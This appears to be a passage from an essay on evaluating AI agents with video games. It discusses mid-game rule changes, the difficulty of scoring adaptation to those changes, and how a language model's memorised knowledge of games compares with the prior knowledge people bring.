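Csaba and colleagues recommend that future games contradict rules the player has already learned, for example by making a safe object deadly or swapping the effects of two objects between levels. None of their own games do this. After such a change, having memorised the original game would not help a model, which would have to detect that its knowledge no longer applied.

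Changing a rule during a game has an advantage over starting with an unusual one, because people and models have both learned the old rule from the same game. With an unusual starting rule, such as cows being dangerous, a researcher can't easily tell whether a model believes more or less firmly than a person that cows are harmless. If ORANGE has opened GREEN on five levels and then starts killing the avatar, recent experience has given both a strong reason to expect ORANGE to be safe, though their starting beliefs may still differ.

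Psychologists have used such changes for decades. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, from 1948, people learn to sort cards by one feature and then have to adjust when the correct feature changes without warning. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. At first, two objects together produce an effect. After a certain number of successes, the rule changes without warning so that a different object can produce the effect alone, and the agent has to work out the rule again from the beginning.

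Researchers have built similar changes into grid worlds. The game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) has hidden "weather" that can alter how reliably actions work. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that records a language model's beliefs about its surroundings as testable rules and withdraws a rule when the evidence counts against it. They report that the system recovered after unannounced changes in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds.

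It is hard to score fairly how a player responds to a changed rule. A player who first touches ORANGE after it becomes deadly will die however well they learn, so the score should depend on what they do next. Scoring is even harder when chance is involved. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* also includes a rule that works only 70% of the time. Even if that rule hasn't changed, it will fail twice in a row 9% of the time and four times in a row about 0.8% of the time. A careful player will therefore wait for more evidence before giving up the old rule, and will look slow next to one who gives it up after a single failure.

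These designs also test a different ability, since a player may be quick to learn a new game but slow to notice that a rule has changed. If only one rule changes, a model that has memorised the game still knows the map and the other rules.

### People recognise games too

The simplest reply to all this is that people also use what they know about how games work. A person who sees GREEN open after collecting ORANGE will think of a door as well. Dubey and colleagues' players still relied on such knowledge when colour blocks hid what the objects were. People in the brain-scanning experiment won 93% of their levels of *Zelda*, more than in any other game, and some of them had probably played the original. (*Zelda* also has fairly simple rules, so familiarity may not be the reason.)

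Removing all such knowledge would therefore test something that people never do, and it may not be possible. Tang and colleagues quote the philosopher David Hume, who asked what justifies any conclusion that goes beyond past experience. A player with no expectations would have no reason to think that a key that opened one door will open the next, or that the same move will have the same effect twice. Researchers who design these tests generally accept this. Tang and colleagues avoided completely fantastical worlds so that players could still use much of what they knew, and ARC Prize's games also rely on basic knowledge about objects. Csaba and colleagues add that a model with broad prior knowledge approaches a new game more like a person than a network trained from scratch does.

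The reply is convincing for general expectations, though a language model's training data probably describes far more games than any person has played. It doesn't justify prior knowledge of the game being tested. Researchers can ask people whether they have played that game before, but with a language model they have to look for signs of memorisation in its play or use games that can't have been in its training data.
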